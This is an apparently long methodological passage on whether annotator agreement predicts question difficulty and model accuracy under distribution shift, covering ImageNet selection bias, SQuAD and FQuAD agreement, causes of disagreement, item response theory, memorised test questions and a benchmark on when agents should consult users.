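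The original judgements also show signs of the same bias. The researchers repeated the matching with five judgements per candidate and set the rest aside. The new images had an average frequency of 0.71 on the judgements used for matching, as intended, but only 0.69 on those set aside. Using fewer judgements increased the drop in accuracy, from 12 points with ten per image to 14 with five. In a third test, they first used separate judgements to remove the worst candidates. Matching then produced a set with almost the same observed frequency, but models scored about 3 points higher on it.

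#### How much of the drop remains

To find out how much of the accuracy drop came from the difference in selection frequency, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the new images to match the original set's frequencies. The simplest way to do this is to group the images by how many of the 40 workers selected them, then reweight the groups as Miller and colleagues did for answer types.

| Method | Remaining drop, in points |
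|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 |
| Reweighting with 5 judgements per image | 8.5 |
| Reweighting with 10 | 7.3 |
| Reweighting with 40 | 5.7 |
| Reweighting with 40, corrected by the jackknife | 4.6 |
| Parametric model of the 40 judgements | 3.6 |

The remaining drop keeps shrinking as the number of judgements grows, so even 40 judgements leave some bias. The last two methods estimate how large the remaining drop would be with an unlimited number.

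The jackknife assumes that the bias is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of workers. Leaving out one worker should therefore increase the bias by its full size divided by n − 1. The method leaves out each worker in turn, measures the average change and multiplies it by n − 1 to estimate the full bias. The researchers think this still corrects too little, because the bias isn't exactly proportional to 1/n.

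The parametric model treats each image's true frequency as unknown and the number of workers who selected it as a random draw that depends on that frequency. The researchers fitted a mixture of three beta distributions to the true frequencies in each set, and a smooth curve to the relationship between true frequency and accuracy. Together, these gave a remaining drop of 3.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 1.5 points. The mix effect described in the previous section was therefore about 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

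Correcting for noise therefore strengthened the case for agreement as a predictor. With ten judgements per image, the two test sets looked equally easy for people, so selection frequency did not seem to explain the drop in model scores. With forty, the new set was harder for people as well as for models, as expected under claim (c). However, this result comes from only one pair of test sets, and it concerns images rather than question answering.

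The correction also weakened the evidence that better models lost less accuracy on the new set. Before the correction, each extra point of accuracy on the original set went with 1.13 extra points on the new one. Afterwards, it went with 1.01 extra points, give or take 0.09.

The exact size of the remaining drop is uncertain. The parametric model does not account for differences between workers, some of whom select images more freely than others, and the researchers expect that including these differences would explain more of the drop. They also point out that the original images passed two rounds of judging, years apart, while the new images passed only the later one. People's standards may have changed between the rounds, which would put the new images at a disadvantage that is hard to measure.

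### What carries over to SQuAD

Recht and colleagues used selection frequency to decide which images went into the test set. Miller and colleagues sorted their questions by agreement only after collecting them, and kept even those on which annotators disagreed. Noise in the agreement groups therefore didn't affect which questions the models answered, so the average drops on Reddit and Amazon don't contain this bias.

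The bias can return when an analyst compares agreement groups or reweights one test set to match another's agreement. Under the assumptions of the mixture formula, reweighting with three annotators would correct less than half of a difference between the two sets. So a small estimated mix effect is weak evidence that the mix didn't matter.

The direction of the error is also harder to predict than it was for images. The Flickr candidates were plainly worse than the original images, so matching was bound to favour the original set. But nobody knows whether clear questions are rarer on Amazon than on Wikipedia. If they are, the analyst may see false drops like those in the example. If they are equally common, misplaced questions will mainly shrink the differences between groups.

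Agreement on a span also differs from agreement on an image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that ImageNet's workers checked one proposed label at a time, without knowing the other categories. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who can't tell them apart may accept a picture of one breed as another. The researchers found that workers as a group often accepted several labels for an object that could have only one. More than a fifth of the images also contained objects from more than one category, so a high selection frequency doesn't show that the label is the only good one.

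SQuAD annotators choose from thousands of possible spans, so three identical answers are stronger evidence of agreement than three yes votes on an image. But one of the three annotators wrote the question, which leaves only two independent readers. Three answers also give only three levels of agreement (all match, two match or none match), while ten yes-or-no votes on an image give eleven.

### How many annotators are enough

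The number of annotators needed depends on whether the analyst wants to measure a whole test set or sort individual questions. *SHOE* (2026), which tests an automatic similarity score against human ratings, justifies using five raters per item by the standard error of their average, σ/√k, where σ is the typical spread of ratings for one item and k is the number of raters. With a spread of 0.761, five raters give a standard error of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 4.

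The spread for agreement is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who would give the most common answer. On an unclear question with p = 0.6, the standard error is 28 percentage points with three annotators, 15 with ten and 8 with forty. Clear and unclear questions in the example differ in agreement by only 35 points, so with three annotators, we often can't tell them apart. Reducing the standard error to 10 points takes 24 annotators per question. At sixteen cents per answer, that would cost about $38,000 for the Amazon set alone.

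Three annotators can be enough for other purposes, such as testing whether a language model can replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes such a test and finds that three annotations per item are sufficient in practice. It recommends at least 100 items and notes that larger panels may matter where people often disagree. The test combines results from many items, so errors on single items can average out, which does not happen when questions are sorted into groups.

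In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) looked for the cheapest way to detect that one model matches human ratings better than another. They simulated a model that rated items as people did and a second model with 30 per cent of its ratings randomly changed. They varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item, using three real collections of ratings.

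The best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 100. For comments rated for toxicity, one rating per item was enough when the researchers compared only the most common rating. For conversations rated for safety and texts rated for offensiveness, the cheapest tests compared the whole spread of ratings and needed 40 to 100 per item. Annotator agreement also measures spread, so these results are evidence against relying on the usual three to five annotators.

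Pandita and colleagues also found that ignoring who gave each rating makes results look too certain. In the toxicity data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation preserved these batches, detecting the difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

SQuAD's workers also answer questions in batches, so a careless worker could lower agreement on every question about a review. The calculations above would not account for this because they treat annotators' mistakes as independent.

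### Checks on the agreement groups

#### Split the annotators

The cheapest check uses two annotators' answers to form the groups and the third to test them. When two annotators match, how often does the third give the same answer? For questions with three answers each, averaging over the three ways of choosing the pair gives

3U / (3U + T)

where U is the number of questions with three matching answers and T the number with two. In the invented example, the result is 92 per cent on the original set and 85 per cent on the shifted one. The gap would warn the analyst that two matching answers mean less on the shifted set, either because it has fewer clear questions or because its annotators were less careful. The public SQuAD files contain everything needed for this calculation.

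#### Add annotators to a sample

An analyst can learn more by buying extra answers for some of the questions. Suppose the analyst picks 500 unanimous questions at random from each of two test sets and collects seven new answers to each question. The 7,000 answers would cost $1,120 at sixteen cents each. In the example, the new annotators would agree with the original answer 93 per cent of the time on the original set and 88 per cent on the shifted one. The difference has a standard error of about 1 point, so the analyst could easily detect it unless the answers are strongly clustered by passage or worker.

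Including the first three answers in this calculation would hide part of the difference, because they match by definition. Extra answers are also useful for the lower-agreement groups, because those groups contain clear questions that one annotator got wrong.

#### Model the noise

Three answers per question aren't enough to estimate the noise directly. They give only two independent numbers, the shares of questions with three and with two matching answers. Even the simple example has three unknowns: the share of clear questions and the two probabilities of giving the most common answer. Many combinations of these would fit the data equally well. Engstrom and colleagues make a similar point about images, where a small number of workers can't reveal the full distribution of true frequencies, however many images they judge. The extra answers from the sample supply the missing information.

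Once the analyst has estimated how many unclear questions each group contains, correcting the scores is simple. In the original set of the example, 5.9 per cent of the unanimous questions are unclear, as are 57.9 per cent of the rest. If c is the model's score on clear questions and u its score on unclear ones, then

0.941c + 0.059u = 93.5
0.421c + 0.579u = 80.5

The solution is c = 95 and u = 70. The same calculation on the shifted set also gives 95 and 70, so the false drops disappear.

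This correction assumes that the score depends on whether the question is clear, not on which answers its annotators gave. Best-match scoring against the same three answers violates that assumption, so the analyst needs one set of annotators for grouping the questions and another for scoring the model, as recommended in the section on measuring agreement.

Real questions also don't divide neatly into clear and unclear, so a more realistic model would let the true level of agreement vary continuously, as Engstrom and colleagues did for images. They got similar results when they used fewer workers or changed the number of beta distributions.

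An analyst who can't buy more answers can still repeat the comparison with fewer. Some questions in SQuAD's development set have more than three answers, so the analyst can group those questions by agreement among two annotators, then three, then four. If the differences between groups keep changing with each added annotator, as the remaining ImageNet drop did, three annotators are too few to estimate those differences reliably.

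## Whether disagreement means a question is difficult

Annotators sometimes disagree because a question is difficult or ambiguous, and Miller and colleagues read disagreement as a rough sign of this. But often one person has marked "in 1041" and another "1041", and new text can change how often that happens without making any question harder. Using forty annotators per question instead of three would show much more precisely how far people disagree, but it still wouldn't show why.

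*Item difficulty* is how likely a stated group of people or models is to answer a question wrongly. The definition has to include the group because most models may get a question wrong that few adults do, or the other way round. *Ambiguity* means that a question has more than one defensible answer. An ambiguous question can still be easy, since a reader may find one of its answers at once.

### Five ways to get different answers

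Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues discussed most of the questions below in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, their 2021 study of the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard.

Annotators can agree on the answer but differ about where it begins and ends. *FQuAD* gives the example of a question asking when Napoleon was crowned, for which "May 1804", "in May 1804" and "1804" are all acceptable. Choosing one of these over another doesn't mean an annotator found the question harder.

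A question can also have *several correct answers*. One in SQuAD asks for two types of Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. The passage lists six types, which make fifteen possible pairs. The official answer is just one pair, and a model can't select most of the others because the two types aren't next to each other in the text.

An *unclear question* has different answers under different readings. The answer to "Who was the first president?" is Rajendra Prasad if the questioner means India, and George Washington if they mean the United States.

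Sometimes an annotator is careless or mistaken. One SQuAD question asks why demand for rentals decreased, but the passage says that the number of good rental homes fell and demand for better housing rose. The question's writer seems to have confused supply with demand. A careful reader might mark nothing, while a hurried one might mark the phrase about demand.

The remaining possibility is *real difficulty*, as in the question "Who did the Normans team up with in Anatolia?" The passage says that some Normans joined Turkish forces and others later served the Armenian state. Rodriguez and colleagues accept only the Turkish forces as the answer, but a reader has to work out which alliance the question is about, and some models chose the wrong one.

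These causes affect a model's score differently. Even a perfect reader would lose points on the question about presidents if it guessed the wrong country, and on the question about Turing machines if it chose a different pair. It would lose little or nothing on the question about Napoleon's coronation. A careless annotator's answer usually doesn't lower the model's score if another annotator gave the right answer, because the score keeps only the best match.

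### What SQuAD's annotators differed about

In SQuAD, annotators seem to disagree mainly about where an answer starts and ends, since Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches between people involved inessential words. On the development set, 19.7 per cent of the human answers they tested matched no other annotator's answer exactly, yet human F1 was 90.5.

They also labelled 192 development-set questions by hand, four from each article, and called 6.1 per cent ambiguous. These included questions without a unique answer and questions on which the researchers rejected the crowd's answer. One asked for "the main goal" of criminal punishment when the passage described only "a major goal". Even if every ambiguous question produced a mismatch, they would explain less than a third of the 19.7 per cent. But the label isn't very stable, since Miller and colleagues called only 1.6 per cent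 ambiguous in a SQuAD sample of the same size.

Agreement also varies with the type of answer. The table compares people with Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression model, which scored 51.0 overall.

| Answer type | Share of questions | Human F1 | Model F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 12.9% | 95.4 | 56.2 |
| Location | 4.4% | 94.1 | 55.4 |
| Date | 8.9% | 93.9 | 72.1 |
| Other number | 10.9% | 92.9 | 62.5 |
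| Other named entity | 15.3% | 92.6 | 52.2 |
| Common noun phrase | 31.8% | 88.3 | 46.5 |
| Adjective phrase | 3.9% | 86.8 | 37.9 |
| Other | 2.7% | 86.1 | 34.8 |
| Clause | 3.7% | 84.5 | 34.3 |
| Verb phrase | 5.5% | 82.4 | 31.2 |

Across the ten types, the human and model scores have a correlation of 0.90, so ranking the types by how well people matched one another would give roughly the same order as ranking them by the model's score.

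Lower agreement on verb phrases than on names doesn't show that verb phrases are harder to understand. A name has clear boundaries, while a verb phrase may or may not include an object, an adverb or a whole clause. The model had a similar problem. It chose a span from the correct sentence 79.3 per cent of the time, so Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that most of the difficulty lay in finding the exact span. People and the model therefore lost points on the same types of answer partly for the same reason, and grouping questions by agreement also groups them, to some extent, by answer type.

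In FQuAD, the scores of a stronger model, CamemBERT-Large (a French relative of BERT), followed human agreement less closely. People matched one another much better on "who" questions than on "where" questions (95.7 F1 against 88.4), but the model did almost equally well on both (93.1 and 92.7). Human exact match on "where" questions was only 66.5, probably because people can name a place with or without a preposition or a wider region. The model had apparently learned to give answers that overlapped well with at least one reference.

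### FQuAD's harder questions

FQuAD describes collecting questions in two rounds. In the second, annotators were asked for more complex questions with more varied styles and types. The paper takes the fall in human exact match on the test questions, from 78.4 to 74.1 per cent, as proof that the second round was harder.

Human exact match fell 4.3 points, but human F1 fell only 1.6, from 92.1 to 90.5. We would expect this pattern if people still chose the same part of the passage but disagreed more about where the answer starts and ends.

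The French dataset's creators use answer length to explain a different gap. People score an F1 of 91.2 on both the full French test set and SQuAD, but their exact match is about 6 points lower on the French set. Not counting articles, French answers average 4.24 words and SQuAD's average 2.72. In both datasets, human exact match falls quickly as answers get longer, while F1 falls much less. Asking for complex questions could easily have produced longer answers in the second round. The creators also note that some SQuAD questions have more reference answers, but that can't explain a difference between the two French rounds, because both collected three answers per question.

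The second round also used different articles, with fifteen in the test set compared with ten in the first round, so some subjects may have had less obvious answers. Comparing answers of equal length from the two rounds would test the explanation based on answer length.

The model's scores also fell. CamemBERT-Large had an F1 of 93.3 and an exact match of 84.6 on the first round's test set, and 92.2 and 82.1 on both rounds together, which implies about 91.5 and 80.5 on the new questions alone. These drops of about 1.8 points of F1 and 4.1 of exact match are almost exactly the same as the drops in human scores. On a small scale, this fits claim (c), since the questions with less agreement also had lower model scores. It doesn't show that the questions were harder to understand, because longer answers would have lowered both human and model scores.

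### Labelled causes for 45,000 questions

Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, asked people to label the causes of disagreement. They used 44,955 questions about images, each with ten answers that were not all identical. About two thirds came from VizWiz, where blind people asked about things they had photographed. The rest came from VQA 2.0, where crowd workers wrote questions to "stump a smart robot". Five new workers looked at each question and its answers and ticked all the reasons that applied from a list of nine. The table counts a reason if at least two workers ticked it.

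| Reason | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question or image | "Where are the baby elephants?" | 81.3% |
| Different levels of detail | "plane" and "Boeing" | 72.9% |
| Synonyms | "round" and "circular" | 68.3% |
| Difficulty | Whether a rash comes from a bug bite | About 3% in VizWiz, 12% in VQA 2.0 |
| Spam | A poor answer to a simple question | 1.1% |

Difficulty was rarely a reason for disagreement, even in VQA 2.0. An earlier study, *Visual Question* (2016), also lists expert skill and human mistakes among the reasons, but Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people seldom choose these explanations when others are available. More than 55 per cent of the questions had three reasons, so one question can count towards several of the percentages.

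The figures can't be carried over to SQuAD, because people answered the visual questions in their own words, which allows more synonyms than copying from a passage. The labellers also saw only the answers, not how long people had taken or how unsure they were, so they may have missed some of the difficulty.

The figure for ambiguity depends on a broad definition. The answers about the elephants included "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad", which could all be true at once. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) calls a question ambiguous only if it has incompatible interpretations, and treats a question with several compatible answers as unambiguous. By that definition, the question about the elephants wouldn't be ambiguous.

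How often questions are unclear also depends on what the reader can see. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the questions in NQ-Open, which come without a passage, were ambiguous. Some were ambiguous because they referred unclearly to events, people or things. In SQuAD, the passage settles many such references. For example, "the first president" is clear enough in an article about India. The same level of disagreement may therefore come mostly from unclear questions in one test and mostly from boundary differences in another.

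### Readers who rated the difficulty

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected data that allow a more direct test of the link between disagreement and difficulty. For part of their dataset, POPQUORN, 459 people from a representative US sample answered 1,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, 305 of them unanswerable. Each question received 4.6 answers on average. The participants also rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

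People who rated a question as easier tended to mark more of the reference answer (higher recall), while less of what people marked tended to be superfluous when they gave the highest difficulty rating (higher precision). Pei and Jurgens suggest that people choose more selectively when a question seems hard, or that hard questions need more specific answers. Either way, perceived difficulty seems to affect how much text people mark, so two annotators who both understood a question might give different spans because one found it harder.

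The study also shows that disagreement depends on who answers. With the question held constant, people with a graduate degree scored 6 F1 points higher than those with only a high-school education, and people aged 50 to 54 scored almost 12 points higher than the youngest group. A panel of three could therefore disagree about a simple passage because one member reads less well than the others.

Pei and Jurgens inspected 50 cases by hand, and their error rates are easy to misuse. All 50 had an F1 below 1, so the sample contains only cases in which the participants' answer and the reference differed. The wording of the results is also unclear, but the numbers fit together if they mean the following:

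- In 12 cases, only the SQuAD reference was correct.
- In 8 cases, only the participants' answer was correct.
- In 2 cases, both were wrong.
- In the other 28 cases, both were acceptable.

On this reading, more than half of the mismatches involved no error, which fits the researchers' remark that people mostly found the right answer but marked too much text. The reference was wrong in 10 of the 50 cases, but this 20 per cent isn't an error rate for SQuAD, because all 50 were mismatches. If a hypothetical 40 per cent of all questions had an F1 below 1, and the rest had no wrong references, the overall rate would be 8 per cent.

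Difficulty ratings can also be unreliable, at least when people predict how others will do. Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, asked three professors to predict how many students would answer each of 112 true-or-false exam questions correctly. The rank correlations between their predictions and the students' results ranged from −0.01 to 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. POPQUORN's participants had just tried to answer the questions themselves, which may have helped them rate difficulty, but a group's answers are still a better measure of how difficult a question is for that group than anyone's opinion.

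### Agreement on hard questions and wrong answers

People can also agree on questions that models find hard. The F1 of Rajpurkar and colleagues' model fell as a question's grammar diverged further from that of the sentence containing its answer, but people's F1 stayed about the same. The gap was larger on the Amazon reviews, where models lost far more than the three human testers did. An analyst who measured difficulty by agreement would have missed most of what made these questions hard for models.

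Agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, either. Napoleon became emperor in May 1804, but his coronation was in December. Asked when he was crowned, three hurried annotators could all mark May if the passage mentioned it first. The question would then count as unanimous, but its only reference answer would be wrong, and a model that answered correctly would score zero. More annotators would help only if some of them read more carefully.

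For the more advanced of the two courses, for example, the professors agreed somewhat about which questions would be hard, but none of them predicted the students' results well.

### Estimating difficulty from models' answers

*Item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates a question's difficulty from who gets it right. It does not require annotators to agree or disagree. In the version with two parameters per question, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

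P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

Here θⱼ is the model's skill and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has an even chance. The second parameter, γᵢ, is the question's *discrimination*, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. For a question with a difficulty of 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Discrimination | Weak model (skill 0) | Strong model (skill 2) |
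|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |
| −1 | 73% | 27% |

Software estimates all the skills, difficulties and discriminations together by looking for the values that best explain which models got which questions right. Recht and colleagues' simple model of image difficulty works similarly but uses a normal curve and gives every image the same discrimination.

Rodriguez and colleagues applied the method to 161 models and 11,873 questions from the SQuAD 2.0 development set, about 1.9 million answers. One of several versions they tried adds a third parameter for each question, feasibility, which multiplies the formula and so limits how often even the best model can answer correctly.

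Flawed questions often have negative discrimination, which means that weak models do better on them than strong ones. The question about demand for rentals had the lowest discrimination, −9.63. By the researchers' estimates, a model with a skill of −1 would match the official answer to that question 61 per cent of the time, and a model with a skill of 0 would match it less than 1 per cent of the time. A likely reason is that better models detected that the passage didn't support the question.

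Rodriguez and colleagues tested this way of finding errors by inspecting sixty questions, ten from each of six groups, such as those with the most negative discrimination, the highest discrimination or the greatest difficulty. Flawed and wrong questions were much more common among those with negative discrimination and those where the fitted model had predicted the answers badly. Ten questions per group is a small sample, and the three people who labelled them agreed only modestly, with a chance-corrected score of 0.344 out of 1.

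The difficulty estimates have the same problem with answer boundaries as human agreement. One question asks what reform followed the Nice Treaty, an agreement between EU countries. The official answer is sixteen words long, and only one of the 161 models matched it exactly. The models' average F1 was 54.6, so many had found at least part of the answer. Yet the question's estimated difficulty was 2.38, much higher than the −1.41 for the question about the Normans in Anatolia, where the models had to choose between two plausible allies. Scoring answers by meaning before fitting the formula would reduce this problem.

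Because the same models answered every question in the SQuAD study, an analyst could fit the formula to all the test sets together, putting the difficulties of Wikipedia and Amazon questions on one scale. The analyst could then check whether average difficulty rises more in the lower-agreement groups, which is a version of claim (b). The analyst should keep some models out of the fit to test whether the estimated difficulties predict those models' errors.

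### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Fitting the formula to models' answers estimates how difficult each question is for models. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) fits it to people's answers instead, then uses the questions to compare language systems with humans. According to *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021), a 2019 study found a positive correlation between human and model responses. A question's difficulty for people therefore partly predicts its difficulty for models, but newer studies suggest that how well it does so varies greatly.

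In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked over 20 language models, up to GPT-5, to rate the difficulty of exam questions. Trials had already shown how difficult the questions were for students, with more than 300 students answering each medical question. The average rank correlation between the models' ratings and the students' results was 0.28 overall and 0.30 on a test of English reading. The researchers also used item response theory to estimate difficulty from which questions the models got wrong, and these estimates matched the students' results even less well than the ratings did. Many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models.

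Similarly, *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the human ranking of questions by difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. It also warns that the estimates become unreliable when the test takers are too alike, especially on easy questions that nearly all of them get right. This is a growing problem for reading tests, because strong models make few errors from which to estimate difficulty.

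Zotos and colleagues found a closer link by using models' uncertainty instead of their errors. They measured nine models' uncertainty on each exam question and trained a simple program to predict the students' results from it. The best rank correlations were 0.81 for one course and 0.58 for the other. These figures are rough because each test used only about a dozen questions, but a model's uncertainty may indicate that a question is hard even when the model answers it correctly.

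None of these studies measures annotator agreement, which can't always be inferred from the share of students who answer correctly. When 95 per cent of students choose the right option, most of them must agree. When only 10 per cent do, agreement would be low if the rest spread out over the wrong options, but high if they all chose the same one.

### When the proxy is good enough

An evaluator may still have good reasons to use agreement. It takes little effort to measure and is available before there are any model errors to analyse, whereas item response theory needs answers from many models to every question. Agreement also often tracks model error, as it did across SQuAD's answer types and FQuAD's two rounds. Someone who only wants to know which answers to double-check, as in claim (a), may not care whether those answers are wrong because of long spans or hard reasoning.

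The cause of disagreement matters more when the text changes. Suppose a model has an F1 of 85 on questions where annotators differ only about the answer's boundaries and 50 on questions that are difficult, and that these scores stay the same under a shift. If difficult questions make up 20 per cent of the low-agreement group on the original set and 50 per cent on the shifted one, the group's score falls from 78 to 67.5. The model seems to have got 10.5 points worse on questions with the same level of agreement, although it handles both kinds as well as before. More annotators wouldn't correct this, because the low agreement is real in both sets and only the proportion due to each cause has changed.

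Something similar could have happened in the Amazon data, where many of the disagreements in the first rows came from yes-or-no questions. On encyclopedia articles, people more often differ over a preposition or an extra phrase.

### Sorting a sample by cause

To find out what low agreement means in a particular pair of test sets, an analyst can label a sample of the questions.

1. Draw questions at random from each agreement group in both sets, without looking at the model's answers. Choosing only the model's errors would repeat the problem with POPQUORN's 50 cases. With 200 questions per group in each set, the share of any cause has a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points. Include unanimous questions, because some will have a wrong answer that everyone gave.

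2. Give each question to two people who can see the passage and the annotators' answers but not the model's. They should record every cause that applies and then choose the main one, using the checks below.

| Check | Cause |
|---|---|
| Do the answers tell the reader the same thing in longer or shorter form? | Span boundaries |
| Could different answers all be right under one reading of the question? | Several correct answers |
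| Is each answer right under a different reading? | Unclear question |
| Does the passage fail to support one of the answers under any reading? | Mistake or difficulty |

3. Use new annotators to separate mistakes from difficulty. If at least four out of five new people give a correct answer, treat the original error as a mistake, and otherwise treat the question as difficult. Suppose people are right 95 per cent of the time on easy questions and 60 per cent on difficult ones. This rule would then classify 98 per cent of the easy questions correctly but would also let through 34 per cent of the difficult ones. Requiring all five to be right would reduce the second figure to 8 per cent, but would misclassify 23 per cent of the easy questions. Five new answers for 300 questions would cost $240.

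4. Compare the two people's labels before they discuss them, and report how often they agreed. If they often confuse two causes, such as unclear questions and several correct answers, combine those causes.

5. Calculate the share of each cause in each agreement group, then the model's score for each cause in both test sets. Rare causes will need more labelling, since a cause that accounts for a tenth of a group provides only 20 questions out of 200. If the scores for each cause barely change between the sets, the group's drop comes mainly from a different mix of causes. If the model loses most on questions that the new annotators also got wrong, low agreement was a sign of difficulty in that group.

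## Other tasks and current language models

Miller and colleagues made their four test sets public in 2020, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the agreement analysis with newer models. Some later studies have run other models on the same questions, and others have compared models' accuracy on agreed and contested items in other tasks. Nearly all of this evidence concerns claim (a), that models score lower where annotators disagree.

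### Later results on the SQuAD sets

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including all four shifted sets. Some models were trained on SQuAD's full training set and others on a few examples from it. A third group were given only one or four SQuAD examples in the prompt (in-context learning), and a fourth were given none (zero-shot).

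Models that do better on SQuAD usually do better on other datasets too, so the researchers measured each model's robustness by comparing it with fully trained models that had the same SQuAD score. A model's architecture and size had little effect on its robustness. Zero-shot and in-context models did better on the other datasets than their SQuAD scores predicted. The best model on SQuAD scored more than 10 points higher on it than the best in-context model, but the two had similar average scores on the other 15 datasets. GPT models trained on a few examples became less robust as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

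Those averages include trivia questions, school exams and film plots, so they reflect changes in the questions as well as in the text. Awadalla and colleagues plot the results for individual datasets but don't give a table of scores. Models did almost as well on the new Wikipedia set as on SQuAD, as they had in 2020. The study doesn't group questions by annotator agreement, but an analyst could split both test sets that way because the original scores come from SQuAD's public development set.

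For later language models, published scores mostly concern SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions. *Question* (2024) compares several models on its 11,873 development questions.

| Model | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.5 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 47.2 |

RoBERTa scored far higher than GPT-4 Turbo, although it is much older and smaller. This is probably partly because GPT-4 Turbo often gave an answer that overlapped with a reference but didn't match it. Exact match and F1 are the same on unanswerable questions, so the 13-point difference between GPT-4 Turbo's two scores comes entirely from the answerable half. The difference there is about 26 points, compared with 5 for RoBERTa.

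The 2026 models that Sekharan and colleagues tested scored above 85 exact match on SQuAD 2.0, but the two studies used different prompts and samples, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. There don't seem to be published scores for models of this generation on the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon sets.

Answer length could also distort a new agreement analysis. Suppose a model answers every question correctly in a ten-word sentence. Its F1 is 0.18 when the reference is one word and 0.46 when the reference is three words. Annotators agree most often on short answers such as names and dates, so this model could score lower on unanimous questions than on contested ones. The analyst should therefore prompt the model for the shortest phrase from the passage that answers the question, and check that it gives one equally often in every agreement group.

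### What counts as a shift for a general model

A model trained only on SQuAD's questions has seen encyclopedia articles but not product reviews, whereas a general language model was probably trained on plenty of both. For the general model, the difference between its SQuAD and Amazon scores compares two tests and doesn't show how well it performs on unfamiliar text.

The comparison can still be useful as a control. Suppose that when the text changes to reviews, a SQuAD-trained model loses 10 points on unanimous questions and 20 on the lowest-agreement group, while a zero-shot model loses 6 and 16 on the same questions. Training on SQuAD accounts for the 4 extra points that the SQuAD-trained model loses in each group, but not for the 10 extra points that both models lose on the lowest-agreement questions. An analyst could make this comparison with real data using the zero-shot models that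 Awadalla and colleagues tested, but would have to repeat it on the probit scale if the models started from different scores.

#### Questions the model has already seen

SQuAD's development questions and answers have been online since 2016, so a language model may have seen them in training. This problem predates chatbots, since three models in the 2020 study had been trained on the development set, as one of their developers told Miller and colleagues.

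Exposure to the original questions can produce the pattern in claim (b) without any shift. Suppose a model would get 90 per cent of unanimous questions and 60 per cent of low-agreement ones right on both test sets. It has memorised the answers to a fifth of the original questions in each group, and none of the shifted ones. Its original scores become

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 100 = 92
0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68

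The model now appears to lose 2 points on unanimous questions and 8 on low-agreement ones. Memorising answers helps most where the model would otherwise fail, so it raises the original score more on low-agreement questions. The probit scale doesn't remove this difference, since the apparent losses there are 0.12 and 0.21. If the model had memorised a fifth of both test sets, every real drop would look a fifth smaller.

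New questions about text published after the model's training would avoid this problem. An analyst could collect them about encyclopedia articles and reviews published in the same month, using the same instructions for both.

#### Too few errors to compare

Strong models also make few mistakes on this kind of test. When given the passage, Sekharan and colleagues' judge model accepted 95.3 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's non-matching answers to answerable questions. If that rate held for all the non-matching answers, about 70 of Claude Opus 4.6's 10,000 answers would be wrong.

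Splitting 70 errors among three agreement groups leaves about 23 in each. A group with 23 errors could easily have had 14 or 32 by chance, so a study could detect only a large difference between the groups. If the judge was too lenient, there are more errors to study, but people would have to find them. Scoring by exact match would give more apparent errors, but many would be differences in wording. Longer passages or harder questions would be a better way to get enough real errors.

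### Accuracy on agreed and contested items

Current language models have been less reliable on tasks that require judgement. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models can identify when an AI agent should check with its user. Each of its 156 short scenarios describes an instruction, its context and a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file. The model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse.

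Three computer-science students answered every scenario. All three agreed on 79, two of the three agreed on 70, and all three differed on the other 7. Ten models answered each scenario five times, and the table shows how often they chose the students' majority answer.

| Model | Unanimous (79 scenarios) | Two to one (70 scenarios) | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.5% | 62.0% | 21.5 |
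| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.3% | 60.3% | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.0% | 57.1% | 21.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.2% | 55.7% | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.2% | 44.9% | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 41.7% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.4% | 47.1% | 24.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 68.6% | 47.4% | 21.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.3% | 44.6% | 18.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.8% | 39.1% | 21.7 |

Every model scored lower on the contested scenarios, by 23 points on average, so claim (a) holds here. But some of the difference comes from the scoring. One of the three students, picked at random, would match the majority on every unanimous scenario and on two thirds of the contested ones, a difference of 33 points. A model can therefore score lower on contested scenarios even if it understands them just as well. The models also gave the same answer all five times about as often on contested scenarios (81 per cent) as on unanimous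 ones (78 per cent).

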